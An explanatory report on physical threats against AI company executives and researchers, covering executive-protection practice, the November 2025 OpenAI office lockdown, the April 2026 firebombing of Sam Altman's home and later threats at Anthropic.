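# Physical security of AI researchers and executives against violence and coercion

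## Who needs protection, from whom, and what does it consist of?

Physical security for AI researchers and executives means preventing other people from attacking, abducting or threatening them. Most of the methods are older than the AI industry. Governments used them to protect presidents and ministers, and large companies adapted them for their own leaders. Companies call this executive protection, and it includes guards, secure transport, home security and threat monitoring for leaders and sometimes their families. The term is a little too narrow for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models (examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta). These companies also depend on researchers who are not executives, some of whom are well known outside their companies.

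### The people at risk

The Security Executive Council's *Executive Targeting Report* (2026) counts 424 incidents between January 2003 and October 2025 in which someone targeted a senior business figure. The council, which advises corporate security chiefs, worked on the count with analysts at Mercyhurst University. The incidents range from assassination and kidnapping to stalking, vandalism, online death threats and peaceful protest, and about a third ended in death or injury.

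Chief executives made up 64% of the targets, which is unsurprising because most outsiders identify a company with its chief executive. Other senior leaders made up 32%, and incidents involving them more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Technology and finance tied as the most affected industries, at 17% each. But the data came from news reports and public records, and journalists write more about famous firms, so the industry figures probably partly reflect how well known the firms are.

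The council's figures leave out everyone below senior leadership, including researchers, so they don't show how often people threaten scientists who have published a famous paper or argued in public about AI. These scientists have some of a chief executive's visibility but usually much less protection. They may also be key people, meaning those whose loss or capture would seriously damage an organisation because few others can do or authorise the same things. Few strangers know the names of ordinary staff, but an angry stranger may come to the building where they work, and some of them have access that a thief would want.

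Relatives and executives' personal staff made up only 3% of the targets the council counted. That figure is likely low, because it includes relatives only where an attacker had clearly picked them as an extension of the executive. Families also receive threats. In the days after the killing of Brian Thompson, the health insurance executive discussed below, a New York man named Shane Daley left messages on a work line used by one of Thompson's relatives, saying that the relative and Thompson's children deserved the same end. Daley pleaded guilty to cyberstalking (Associated Press, *New York man pleads guilty to cyberstalking in threats to relative*, 2026). After the software company WiseTech Global announced that it would cut nearly 2,000 jobs because of AI, its chief executive received a handwritten threat against his family (Dunham, *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*, 2026).

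### The sources of danger

People with a grievance believe that the company has wronged them personally, for example by firing them or refusing a claim, and they want redress or, failing that, revenge. Personal grievances motivated only about 15% of the incidents in the Security Executive Council's data but 28% of the violent ones, and 70% of the assailants with personal motives carried weapons. Some are insiders. Of all assailants, 18% had a work connection to the target, often as a current or dismissed employee.

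An ideological attacker wants to stop something or draw public attention to it, and targets the victim as a representative of a company or technology. Activism was the most common motive in the council's data, at 38%, but this figure includes non-violent incidents as well as violent ones. Activism accounted for 66% of the non-violent incidents, mostly demonstrations, which can be unpleasant outside someone's home but are different from an armed attack.

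Criminals after money want a ransom or anything they can steal. They accounted for 52% of the violent incidents, though they attract less political comment than the other two groups. A reputation for wealth is enough to make an executive their target, regardless of the executive's opinions.

States want to know how a company trains its models and what it plans to do next, and they may want a copy of the model itself. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and cannot fully write it down, so a state can get it only through a person. The council's published statistics have no separate category for states. The compilers also excluded the suspicious deaths of businesspeople in Russia and elsewhere because they lacked evidence about who was responsible. A count based on newspaper reports would miss most of a competent intelligence service's work anyway, because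 such a service tries to keep its work out of the news.

Real attackers do not always keep to one motive. The best-known recent one had both a personal complaint and a political one.

### The killing of Brian Thompson

On 4 December 2024, Thompson, the chief executive of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare, was walking to his company's investor conference at a Manhattan hotel when Luigi Mangione shot him from behind. Thompson was alone (WNYC, *Mangione pleads guilty in federal court, leaving fate of state trial uncertain*). Mangione had never worked for Thompson. He later told the court that he had struggled with his insurance company after breaking his back, and police found writings about the insurance industry among his possessions.

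Soon after Brian Thompson's murder, many companies took their leaders' biographies off their websites, according to two consultants writing in ASIS International's *6 Months After Brian Thompson's Murder, What's Changed About Executive Protection?* (ASIS is the main American association of security managers). Morrison (2026), in *Executive Security*, also lists larger in-house teams, continuous threat monitoring, and briefings that include spouses and children. In a 2025 survey described in ASIS International's *The Main Impediment to Executive Protection?*, 70% of security professionals reported more emphasis on executive protection than two years before.

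The public reaction also frightened executives. One poll found that 41% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought the killing acceptable, and donors have given Mangione's defence fund more than $1.6 million. Yet the two consultants, who had a commercial interest in raising alarm, counted only a handful of suspected copycat attacks in the first six months. They could not tell whether attacks had increased or were only being reported more often.

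Boards were already providing more security for executives before Thompson was killed in Manhattan, and his death seems to have reinforced the trend. The share of S&P 500 companies giving executives security perquisites (personal benefits that a listed company must disclose) rose from 23.6% in 2021 to 37.8% in 2025, according to Chen's *Early Look*. The largest yearly increase came in 2024, and Thompson was not killed until December of that year.

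Mangione pleaded guilty in federal court on 14 August 2026 to interstate stalking resulting in death and cyberstalking resulting in death. The judge, Margaret Garnett, had dismissed the murder and firearms charges in January, which ruled out a death sentence. She is due to sentence him on 18 December and can impose life. A former prosecutor told Miller (2026), in *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*, that the advisory guidelines range is roughly 24 to 30 years. The Jerusalem Post's *Luigi Mangione asks judge for 25-year sentence for health insurance CEO killing* reports that his lawyers asked on 5 December for no more than 25 years. It says he apologised to the victim's family in an attached letter and wrote that his supporters were wrong to celebrate him.

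Mangione still faces separate New York State charges, including second-degree murder, and has not been convicted of them. His lawyers argue that the federal plea bars a second prosecution for the same act, while the Manhattan district attorney argues that the crimes are legally distinct. The next hearing is on 10 December. One former prosecutor whom Miller interviewed thought the judge was highly unlikely to drop the murder charge, and another thought the outcome was uncertain.

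### The layers of protection

No single measure would deal with all of these people, so security managers use several in layers, starting far from the victim and ending close by. ASIS published a standard for this work in September 2025. Its survey of the same year gives a rough idea of how many organisations use each measure. The results probably make the organisations look better than they are, because respondents rated their own employers and the sponsor, Everbridge, sells emergency management software.

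Protection starts with limiting what a stranger can find out. Companies remove home addresses, relatives' names and travel plans from the web where they can, and some commission what Security Today (2026) calls a Public Information and Exposure Report, an inventory of what can be found about one person. This is meant to keep an attacker from learning where someone will be and when. But Mangione got details of the investor conference by contacting UnitedHealthcare and posing as an investor. Removing information from websites would not have prevented that, though checking his identity might have. Researchers are even harder to hide, because scientific careers depend largely on publishing under one's own name.

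The next part of protection is protective intelligence, which means collecting and sorting information about possible attackers before they act. ASIS International's *Benchmarking* reports that 82% of organisations with a protection programme use openly available sources and 79% monitor social media. Most of what they find is harmless anger online, so someone has to judge which of the people posting might be dangerous.

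That decision is called threat assessment, which means judging from a person's behaviour and circumstances how likely they are to attack. The US Secret Service, which pioneered the field, studied 83 people who attacked prominent Americans, or came close to it, between 1949 and 1996, and found that they rarely sent threats to the target beforehand. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) concluded in *Threat Assessment* that investigators who wait for a threat may overlook better evidence of danger. In the survey, companies were better at gathering warnings than at judging them. Half of the security professionals said that their organisations fully monitor online threats, but only a third had fully adopted behavioural profiling, the closest item on the list to threat assessment.

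Secure transport and guards protect against attackers who went unnoticed or could not be stopped earlier. A driver and a suitable car shorten the time a person spends exposed on a pavement. Guards watch for threats, block attackers and get the person out, and an advance agent may inspect the destination before a trip. In about three quarters of the approaches and attacks in the Security Executive Council's data, the assailant came directly up to the target, which supports having a guard alongside. It is less clear how often guards prevent harm, because the council's compilers found that public accounts of non-fatal attacks rarely showed whether security staff had made any difference.

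Homes need their own protection because many attackers go there. Residences were the site of 44% of the incidents involving male executives and 64% of those involving women. Alarms and cameras detect an intruder, while strong doors and sometimes a safe room delay him until help comes. Clients used to resist many of these measures, but James Hamilton, a former FBI agent who runs a protection firm, told Dunham that executives now accept safe rooms and armoured cars that advisers had been recommending for 20 years. The firebomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 probably strengthened the case for such measures. A spouse who dislikes living under cameras can still end a home security programme almost alone.

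Office access control is the layer of security that covers all staff, including those no one has ever threatened. Badges, gates and receptionists keep outsiders out, and much of the daily effort goes into preventing tailgating, which means following someone in after they have badged through a door. Preventing it is awkward because polite people have to shut doors on strangers. Access control also does little to stop an attacker who works there, unless the company cancels badges promptly and pays attention when colleagues are worried.

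Emergency response limits the damage when other protections fail. Staff need to know who calls the police, who gives first aid, and when to order a lockdown. A lockdown keeps staff inside and outsiders out while somebody checks a threat. Of the organisations with protection programmes, 63% had a specific plan for an assault or assassination attempt, and 18% had no specific plan for any kind of incident.

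Few companies test well whether their protection works. The most common way to evaluate a programme, used by 68%, was to ask the executives, and 30% had no formal evaluation. Nearly half of the security professionals named executives' failure to comply as one of their three biggest obstacles. So the executives who don't comply with their protection are often the ones who evaluate it, and at most companies executives also control the budget.

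### Violence and coercion

Most of these measures were developed in response to attackers who want to hurt or frighten someone. Coercion instead uses violence or the threat of it to force a person to hand over information or access, do work, or make a decision. Someone seeking revenge can achieve it by killing the victim, but a kidnapper who wants a password needs the victim alive and able to provide it, and a foreign intelligence officer who wants to learn how a model was trained may need weeks of cooperation. The two kinds of attack can overlap, as when someone threatens to kill an executive to frighten them into stopping a project.

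Guards and walls help in both cases, since a kidnapper also has to reach the victim. A company can also reduce what an attacker would gain from coercion, but it can't do the same for attacks driven by hatred, so the following rules would not have protected Thompson. If two people in different places must approve the release of a secret file, terrorising one of them is not enough. If an engineer can see only the systems her work requires, she has less to give up.

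The warning signs also differ. An aggrieved person may rage online for months, which gives monitoring a chance to find him. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to post anything, and its first approach may look like a job offer. Often only the victim knows about the pressure, and the coercer has ordered them to keep quiet. The company then depends on that employee to report it, and few will if they expect to lose their job for doing so.

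Corporate planning only partly addresses coercion. In the ASIS International survey, 57% of organisations had a specific plan for a kidnapping, slightly fewer than had one for an assault, and the questionnaire did not cover blackmail or pressure on relatives. Security professionals rated bodyguards for an executive's family the least important of 22 measures, and 42% said their organisations provided none. That ranking is defensible if the main worry is a gunman looking for the chief executive, but much less so if the worry is coercion, because an attacker can coerce a well-protected person by threatening their child.

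## What happened when OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025?

OpenAI had to use several of these layers at once on Friday 21 November 2025, when it told staff in San Francisco to stay inside because a man who had protested there might be coming to hurt them. The warning came from Stop AI, a small protest group that the man, Sam Kirchner, then 27, had co-founded. Nobody attacked the offices. Kirchner disappeared, and no court has tested his former colleagues' claims about him.

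### Stop AI before the lockdown

Kirchner and others founded Stop AI in 2024 to campaign for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks). They had met through PauseAI, a larger group that forbids its volunteers to break the law or obstruct anyone, and they thought its methods too gentle. Stop AI's members were willing to block doors and go to jail, but the group called itself nonviolent. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a critical account of the movement, cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers.

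OpenAI was the group's main target. Members blocked its entrance in September and October 2024. On 22 February 2025 they chained and padlocked the front door of one of its offices, then sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and they refused. In 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, one of the group's main organisers, of trespassing, interfering with business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

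KQED reported that in early November 2025 a member of the activists' legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The activists were a nuisance to OpenAI, but they acted in public and without weapons, and by then the company's security staff probably knew the regular protesters by sight.

The trouble inside the group began on Sunday 16 November. Kaufmyn and Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, say Kirchner quarrelled with the others about the wording of messages for a demonstration and walked out. Hall says Kirchner came to him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Hall says Kirchner was apologetic the next day but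 told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

Members called the San Francisco police that Monday but say nothing came of the call. They expelled Kirchner and otherwise kept the matter private for the next few days. The group later said in a public statement, quoted by Techdirt, that it had been in contact with him as late as Thursday evening and had not considered him an immediate threat.

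### Friday 21 November

Just before 4 a.m. Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI.

He was supposed to speak on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. with two other members facing trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. The press release for the event, which Techdirt's writer found later, quoted him as saying that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) was equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved. He missed his court hearing that day, and the judge issued a bench warrant for his arrest.

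Members of the group went to his home that morning and found it unlocked. His laptop and phone were still there, but he and his bicycle were gone. The members called the police again and contacted security staff at the big American companies working on superintelligence.

At about 11 a.m., police received an emergency call about someone making threats near an OpenAI office in Mission Bay, a district on the San Francisco waterfront, and sent officers there. The time comes from *Alleged Threat Sends OpenAI's Mission Bay HQ Into Lockdown* (2025), an AI-assisted local news report by Hoodline, which got it from another outlet.

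An OpenAI employee wrote on the company's Slack that an activist from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been on site before. WIRED reported the message that day, and Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quotes it. Security staff circulated three photographs of the man, asked anyone who saw him to get in touch, and told employees to stay inside. A senior member of the security team tried to reassure employees, writing that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the company was taking measured precautions while it assessed the situation.

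Employees were also advised to take off their badges when they left and to avoid wearing anything with the OpenAI logo. This suggests that the order to stay inside was either short or less strict than the word "lockdown" implies. By the next day neither OpenAI nor the police had put out a full statement, and the reports are much clearer about how the lockdown began than about when it ended.

### How good was the information?

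The best-supported fact is that someone called the police and officers responded. In early December, the San Francisco Standard reported that police were still searching for Kirchner and warning that he could be armed and dangerous. The newspaper also reported that, on the day of the lockdown, callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". This is stronger evidence of what the callers said than of what Kirchner said, and it is weaker still as evidence of what he meant to do.

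Hoodline traces the suggestion that he might already have bought weapons to a different source, police radio traffic archived on Citizen, an app that tracks reports of crime. The same traffic included a suspect's name and the possibility that he would go to other OpenAI sites. Officers often relay callers' claims over the radio before anyone has checked them, so the traffic shows only what the police were looking into.

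The accounts of the assault, the quarrel over money and Kirchner's loss of faith in nonviolence all come from Stop AI's members. In its statement, published on 22 November, the group named Kirchner and said that the man he hit feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. But the group also said that it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that he had a weapon or the means to get one.

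That statement is hard to reconcile with callers reporting threats of murder. Different members may have heard different things. The group may have toned down its public version, or a frightened caller may have described the worst case because Monday's call had achieved nothing. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, and Kirchner has not given his side.

Some retellings also made the story more definite than it was. Hall said he had worried about what Kirchner might spend the money on, but City Journal reported that Hall had refused to let him buy a weapon with it. Police warned that Kirchner *could* be armed, but Futurism's headline was *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*. A warning can easily be changed in the same way before it reaches a security team, so the team has good reason to find out who heard the original words and speak to that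 person directly.

There may also not have been anyone near the offices. Wilkins and City Journal both noted at the time that it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man making the threats. The later reports make it more likely that the 11 a.m. call was about him, because his fellow members had contacted the police about him that day. If one of them made the call, it probably described what they feared he would do, and "near" an OpenAI office may only have been where the police sent officers.

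### The disappearance

Kirchner's friends looked for him every day for the next two weeks. Two people who knew him thought he had probably gone camping. Others feared for his life, and Stop AI had said in its statement that he might be a danger to himself as well as to others. The group also wrote to him publicly that, as far as it knew, he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from".

During the search for Kirchner, in early December, police arrested the group's other co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. In April, after the attack on Altman's home and an alleged threat at OpenAI's headquarters, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had lost its momentum once Kirchner vanished. Techdirt and other critics blamed the movement's warnings of human extinction for what had happened to him, but that claim is still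 disputed.

At a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, a reporter asked her about Kirchner. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes how she turned to the livestream camera, told him the group was worried about him, and asked him to get in touch. No one in Stop AI had seen him since he vanished. He was still missing in July, according to Kahan's (2026) Hebrew-language article for the Israeli news site ynet, and no sighting or arrest seems to have become public by early December.

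The bench warrant is for missing a court date in the protest case. It does not accuse him of threatening anyone.

### How a lockdown works

Companies have to decide on a lockdown quickly and with poor information, so they usually let a security manager order one without finding an executive first. The manager wants to know whether the person causing concern has a particular place in mind, whether he can get a weapon, and above all where he is now. On Friday morning, nobody knew where Kirchner was, but the staff knew he had been to the San Francisco offices before. If he had been at home, police could have talked to him there, and the offices could perhaps have stayed open with an extra guard at the door.

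"Lockdown" can mean two rather different orders. When the danger is outside, staff lock the outer doors and stop people coming and going, while work continues more or less as normal. When an attacker is already in the building, people lock themselves into rooms and stay quiet and out of sight, or get out if they can. OpenAI's order looks like the first kind. Evacuation would have made less sense, because it would have moved hundreds of people from behind a locked door onto the street, where a gunman might have been waiting.

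An outside lockdown mainly gives the police time to arrive before an attacker gets in. It also makes tailgating much harder, because a receptionist who expects no one to come in can stop anyone who tries. Photographs help staff recognise a particular man. Following the advice about badges and logos makes employees harder for a stranger to pick out on a train or in a café, but it helps less on the pavement outside an office, where anyone coming out is likely to work there.

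A lockdown gives almost no protection to employees who are at home, travelling or at a conference. They may not know about the threat unless the company messages all staff, not only those in the building. This gap in protection is large for senior leaders, because attackers so often go to their homes rather than the office. A lockdown can also leave guards and reception staff closest to the danger. If the attacker is an employee who is already inside, locking the outer doors keeps him in with everyone else.

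Ending a lockdown is simple if the police find the person. Otherwise the manager has to judge when the danger has fallen far enough, perhaps after officers have searched the area and the places where he might be. But Kirchner has been missing for more than a year, and no company can stay locked down that long, so at some point it has to switch to precautions it can keep up for months, such as extra guards, stricter badge checks and his photograph at reception. Staff who are still frightened may think the company is declaring the danger over, so it should tell them that the threat is unresolved and what has replaced the lockdown.

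The evidence that lockdowns save lives is thinner than their popularity suggests. Much of the research is on school drills, where it is easier to measure whether pupils follow the procedure or are frightened by practising it than whether it would stop a gunman. Real attacks are rare and differ in too many ways for a clean comparison between buildings that locked down and buildings that didn't. Cases like OpenAI's, where a threatening person is missing and may never come, are even harder to study because most end with nothing happening and never reach the news. The argument for locking the doors is therefore mostly practical, since the doors are already there and an attacker who can't get in has fewer people to attack.

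### Was the lockdown justified?

The lack of an attack tells us little about how serious the threat was. Kirchner may never have intended to hurt anyone, or he may have intended to and then changed his mind. He could also have set out for the offices and turned back when he saw police, although no published account suggests this. Employees inside the offices could not have told these possibilities apart.

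It's fairer to judge the decision by what OpenAI knew late that morning. People who knew Kirchner well had said that he had hit a colleague, given up on nonviolence, and was now missing. The company was his group's main target. The lockdown took up some working hours and frightened a lot of people, but that harm was modest, so a short lockdown seems reasonable even if the chance of an attack was low. Locking down after every angry post would not be justified, because staff may ignore a lockdown after several false alarms.

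The most useful part of the case for other companies is probably that the warning came from other protesters. The Secret Service study found that attackers rarely threaten their targets first, and Stop AI knew of no threat that Kirchner had made to a company. If OpenAI had relied on monitoring its own inbox, it might have had no warning. The protesters who noticed a change in Kirchner wanted OpenAI shut down, and several faced prosecution over their blockades. They alerted the police anyway, knowing that the story would embarrass their movement, and even City Journal gave them credit for it in an article about the dangers of radicalisation. A company that treats every protester as a potential attacker would make such warnings less likely.

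The group was late to warn the companies, though. Hall says he heard the remark about nonviolence on Monday, but by the group's account, it didn't warn them until Friday, after it had found Kirchner's home empty. With four more days, OpenAI could have briefed its guards quietly. More importantly, someone trained in threat assessment could have tried to talk to Kirchner, or to the people around him, while they still knew where he was.

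## What happened in the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and in the threats since?

Early on 10 April 2026, less than five months after OpenAI's lockdown, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges against him, and there is no report of a conviction.

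### The morning of 10 April

Most of the detail comes from an affidavit that FBI agent Villalobos swore on 13 April to obtain an arrest warrant (*Criminal Complaint*, 2026), and no jury has heard the evidence. The agent had to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Moreno-Gama had committed the crimes, and left out facts that weren't needed to show it.

Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama threw the lit device at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a driveway gate, and then fled. In a message quoted by Mission Local (2026), OpenAI's security team told employees that the device had landed nearby and gone out, with minimal damage. By early May, officials had not said whether Altman was home at the time, according to the Associated Press (2026).

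San Francisco police emailed their officers a photo of a young man in a hoodie holding what looked like a bottle. According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5:00 a.m. and hit the glass doors with a chair. Guards reported that he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Cameras recorded him holding a jug of kerosene as security staff approached. Mission Local reported that police officers recognised him and arrested him. He also had incendiary devices, a lighter and a document.

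News reports usually put the two events an hour or less apart, but the times in the affidavit are more than 80 minutes apart. Reporters may have counted from 4:12 a.m., when officers responded to the fire. The longer gap matters more to a security team because it is the time the team has to warn guards at other buildings after an attack on an executive's home. The published accounts don't show whether OpenAI's guards were warned. The photo seems to have let officers quickly connect the man with the chair to the fire across town.

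### The document

Villalobos describes a document in three parts, apparently by Moreno-Gama. He wrote, under his own name and the title "Your Last Warning", that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the apparent names and addresses of investors and of AI companies' chief executives and board members. The middle part was about "our impending extinction", the danger he thought AI posed to humanity. The document ended with a letter telling Altman, if he lived, to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself.

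If Moreno-Gama wrote all this, it is the strongest public evidence that he meant to kill someone and not just frighten people. The phrase "killed/attempted to kill" fits someone writing before the attack, who could not know how it would end.

The list also created a risk for other people in the industry. On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college in Texas. Villalobos does not say whether that version included the addresses. If it did, someone else could have used them even after Moreno-Gama's arrest.

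Prosecutors have raised the possibility of terrorism but have not charged it. Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) that his office would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime, so the label would matter mostly at sentencing. The published parts of the document are about company leaders and investors and don't make clear whether he also hoped to influence the government.

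### The charges

The federal complaint contains two charges. The first, possession of an unregistered firearm, concerns the Molotov cocktail, because federal law classes incendiary devices as firearms. It carries up to 10 years in prison. The second, attempting to destroy property by fire or explosives, carries between five and 20 years, but the law covers only property used in interstate commerce or in an activity that affects it. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Jones v. United States* (2000) that an ordinary owner-occupied home does not qualify, so this charge probably depends mostly on what happened at the headquarters.

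The attempted murder charges are in state court, where American prosecutors normally bring such charges when the victim is a private citizen. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins has charged eight counts, including two of attempted murder. Others include attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and possession of an incendiary device. The Associated Press reported that the penalties range from 19 years to life. Jenkins alleges that Moreno-Gama tried to kill both Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

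Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. A week later his lawyers asked Judge Kenneth Wine to release him without bail or set it at $10,000. They said that he had no criminal record, that his family and church strongly supported him, and that nobody was hurt. One of them, Nuha Abusamra, asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, called accusations of preferential treatment "offensive and untrue". Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Wine said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". He kept Moreno-Gama in custody, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public.

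Trevisan told the judge that Moreno-Gama had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, and drive from Texas. She said he wanted to kill the people in the house, or to drive them out with fire and kill them as they left. The affidavit lists no gun among the items police took from him, but two days after the attack a housekeeper found a firearm in a hotel room registered to him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). If that was the gun he brought from Texas, he seems to have left it behind that night. He could still be guilty of attempted murder, since setting fire to a house at night can kill whoever is inside, but it would be harder to prove that he planned to shoot people as they came out.

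The state case has moved slowly. The next step is a preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The court first scheduled it for 15 May. On 8 July, after Moreno-Gama asked for more time, a judge set it for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). There is little news coverage after that, and the outcome of the August hearing does not seem to have become public by early December. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026), published on 29 October, mentions no development after the charges except the plea of not guilty.

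Even less information is available about the federal case. Moreno-Gama first appeared in federal court on 1 May, when a magistrate judge put him in the custody of the US Marshals and scheduled a preliminary hearing for 12 May. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes that appearance, but later reports don't mention the outcome of the 12 May hearing. In June, Maxwell described the federal charges as still pending.

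The order in which the federal and state cases finish could matter, because California law can stop the state from trying someone for an act on which a federal court has already convicted or acquitted them. Luigi Mangione's lawyers are making a similar argument in New York, using his federal plea to fight the state's charges.

### Mental illness and intent

The defence has publicly focused on Moreno-Gama's state of mind and has not suggested that someone else threw the bottle. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said on 14 April that he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him (Rodriguez, 2026, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*). In early May she added that he had a history of autism and mental illness. Jenkins replied that there was no evidence of mental health problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission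 to be".

Later evidence supports Ward's claim that he was mentally ill. At the bail hearing she said that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis. He had been seeing a psychiatrist since February, two months before the attack, and had more than one diagnosis. In July the court heard that one of these was serious enough to qualify him for mental health diversion, a Californian procedure that lets a judge pause a prosecution for treatment and drop the charges if the treatment succeeds. Ward told reporters that he had been acutely psychotic at the time of the attack and was now receiving care. Prosecutors have not been able to check all of this. Trevisan complained in May that they had received the doctor's report with most of it blacked out, and Ward replied that they were not yet entitled to more.

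His illness doesn't settle whether he is guilty. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and Ward has said he had no desire to harm anyone. A jury could accept that he was psychotic and still conclude from the document that he meant to kill Altman. His weeks of planning don't show that he was well either, because people with delusions can rent cars and book hotels. If he pleaded insanity, the court would have to decide whether he could understand what he was doing or tell that it was wrong.

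Diversion would let him avoid a state trial, but it looks unlikely for now. Maxwell reported in June that the defence was seeking it, but Ward said in July that the defence was not pursuing it at the time. A judge could grant it only if treating him outside prison would not put the public at too much risk, and Wine had already found him dangerous. Diversion would not end the federal case.

The evidence of psychosis also makes it harder to blame the attack on a movement. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, notes that some people online blamed "AI doomers", who believe that AI threatens human survival. The document uses their language about extinction, but Ward says that Moreno-Gama had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger. Many people also hold similar beliefs without attacking anyone. He may have chosen his target because of the arguments and acted when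 he did because of his illness, but nobody has shown how much each contributed.

### The search for an accomplice

In June it emerged that police were looking for a young woman who might have helped him. Maxwell, drawing on records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that she phoned his San Francisco hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout for him. He had arrived there on 6 April. He spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in far northern California, and returned to the same hotel on 9 April, the day before the attack. The authorities have not explained the trip to Redding.

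This is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The caller could have been a friend or relative who knew nothing about his plans, or someone he had just met. But police had good reason to look for her, because an accomplice might still have had the list of executives. No later report seems to identify her or mention a second arrest over the firebombing.

### Gunfire near the house

On 12 April, two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's property. Police arrested two people. When Nolan wrote about the shooting on 16 April, it was unclear whether it had anything to do with Altman, so it would be wrong to count it as a second attack on him.

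The timing of the shots looked suspicious because a widely reported attack can inspire imitators. But the publicity also makes police and reporters pay attention to a nearby gunshot that they might otherwise have treated as ordinary city crime. A security team would have to take the shots seriously until it knew more.

### Threats at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is also based in San Francisco. Its known incidents in 2026 involved threats but no reported violence. Most of the details come from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Lin.

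A few days after the attack on Altman's home, a man tailgated an employee into the lobby of an Anthropic office and told a security guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". The published account doesn't mention an arrest or show whether he meant this as a threat, a prediction or a garbled warning about somebody else. A guard would have to act in any of these cases, and it would help to learn quickly whether the man was describing his own plans.

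Also in April, a man who had used a false identity in a job application to Anthropic allegedly wrote online that he would harm employees' children. He described this as punishment for the company, which he accused of stealing his work. Police classified the posts as a terroristic threat, which in American law means a threat of serious violence, with or without a political motive, but they made no arrest. The false identity may have made him harder to find.

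These threats targeted people whom executive protection usually leaves out. A company can guard its chief executive's family, but not the children of every engineer. It can warn parents and help them speak to schools and the police, though this means frightening hundreds of families over someone who may never act on the threats.

In June a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. He gave no sign of caring about AI policy. Companies with millions of customers receive threats from a few of them, so a frontier AI company that sells subscriptions to the public will have this problem even if nobody objects to its research. In August Anthropic reported another customer to the police after he typed a threat against its chief executive, Dario Amodei, into Claude.

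### The public incidents

The table lists the incidents described so far at the two companies. It leaves out the case of a former OpenAI engineer because he is accused of spying, not violence. Federal prosecutors charged him in the autumn with secretly recording meetings in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. In early December they were asking a judge to return him to custody, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports.

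| Date | Target | Act | Physical harm | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | OpenAI staff | Reported threats; office lockdown | None | Suspect missing; no known charge over the threats |
| 10 April 2026 | Altman's home | Molotov cocktail | Burnt gate; no injuries | Moreno-Gama charged in state and federal court; not-guilty plea in the state case; no verdict reported |
| 10 April 2026 | OpenAI headquarters | Alleged attempt to break in and burn the building | No injuries | Part of the same two cases |
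| 12 April 2026 | Unclear; near Altman's property | Gunfire | None reported | Two arrests; link to Altman unclear on 16 April |
| April 2026 | Anthropic executive | Tailgating into a lobby; talk of a killing | None reported | None reported |
| April 2026 | Children of Anthropic employees | Online threats | None reported | Police report; no arrest |
| June 2026 | Anthropic office | Customer's message about a pistol | None reported | None reported |
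| August 2026 | Amodei | Threat typed into Claude | None reported | Report to police; account ban |

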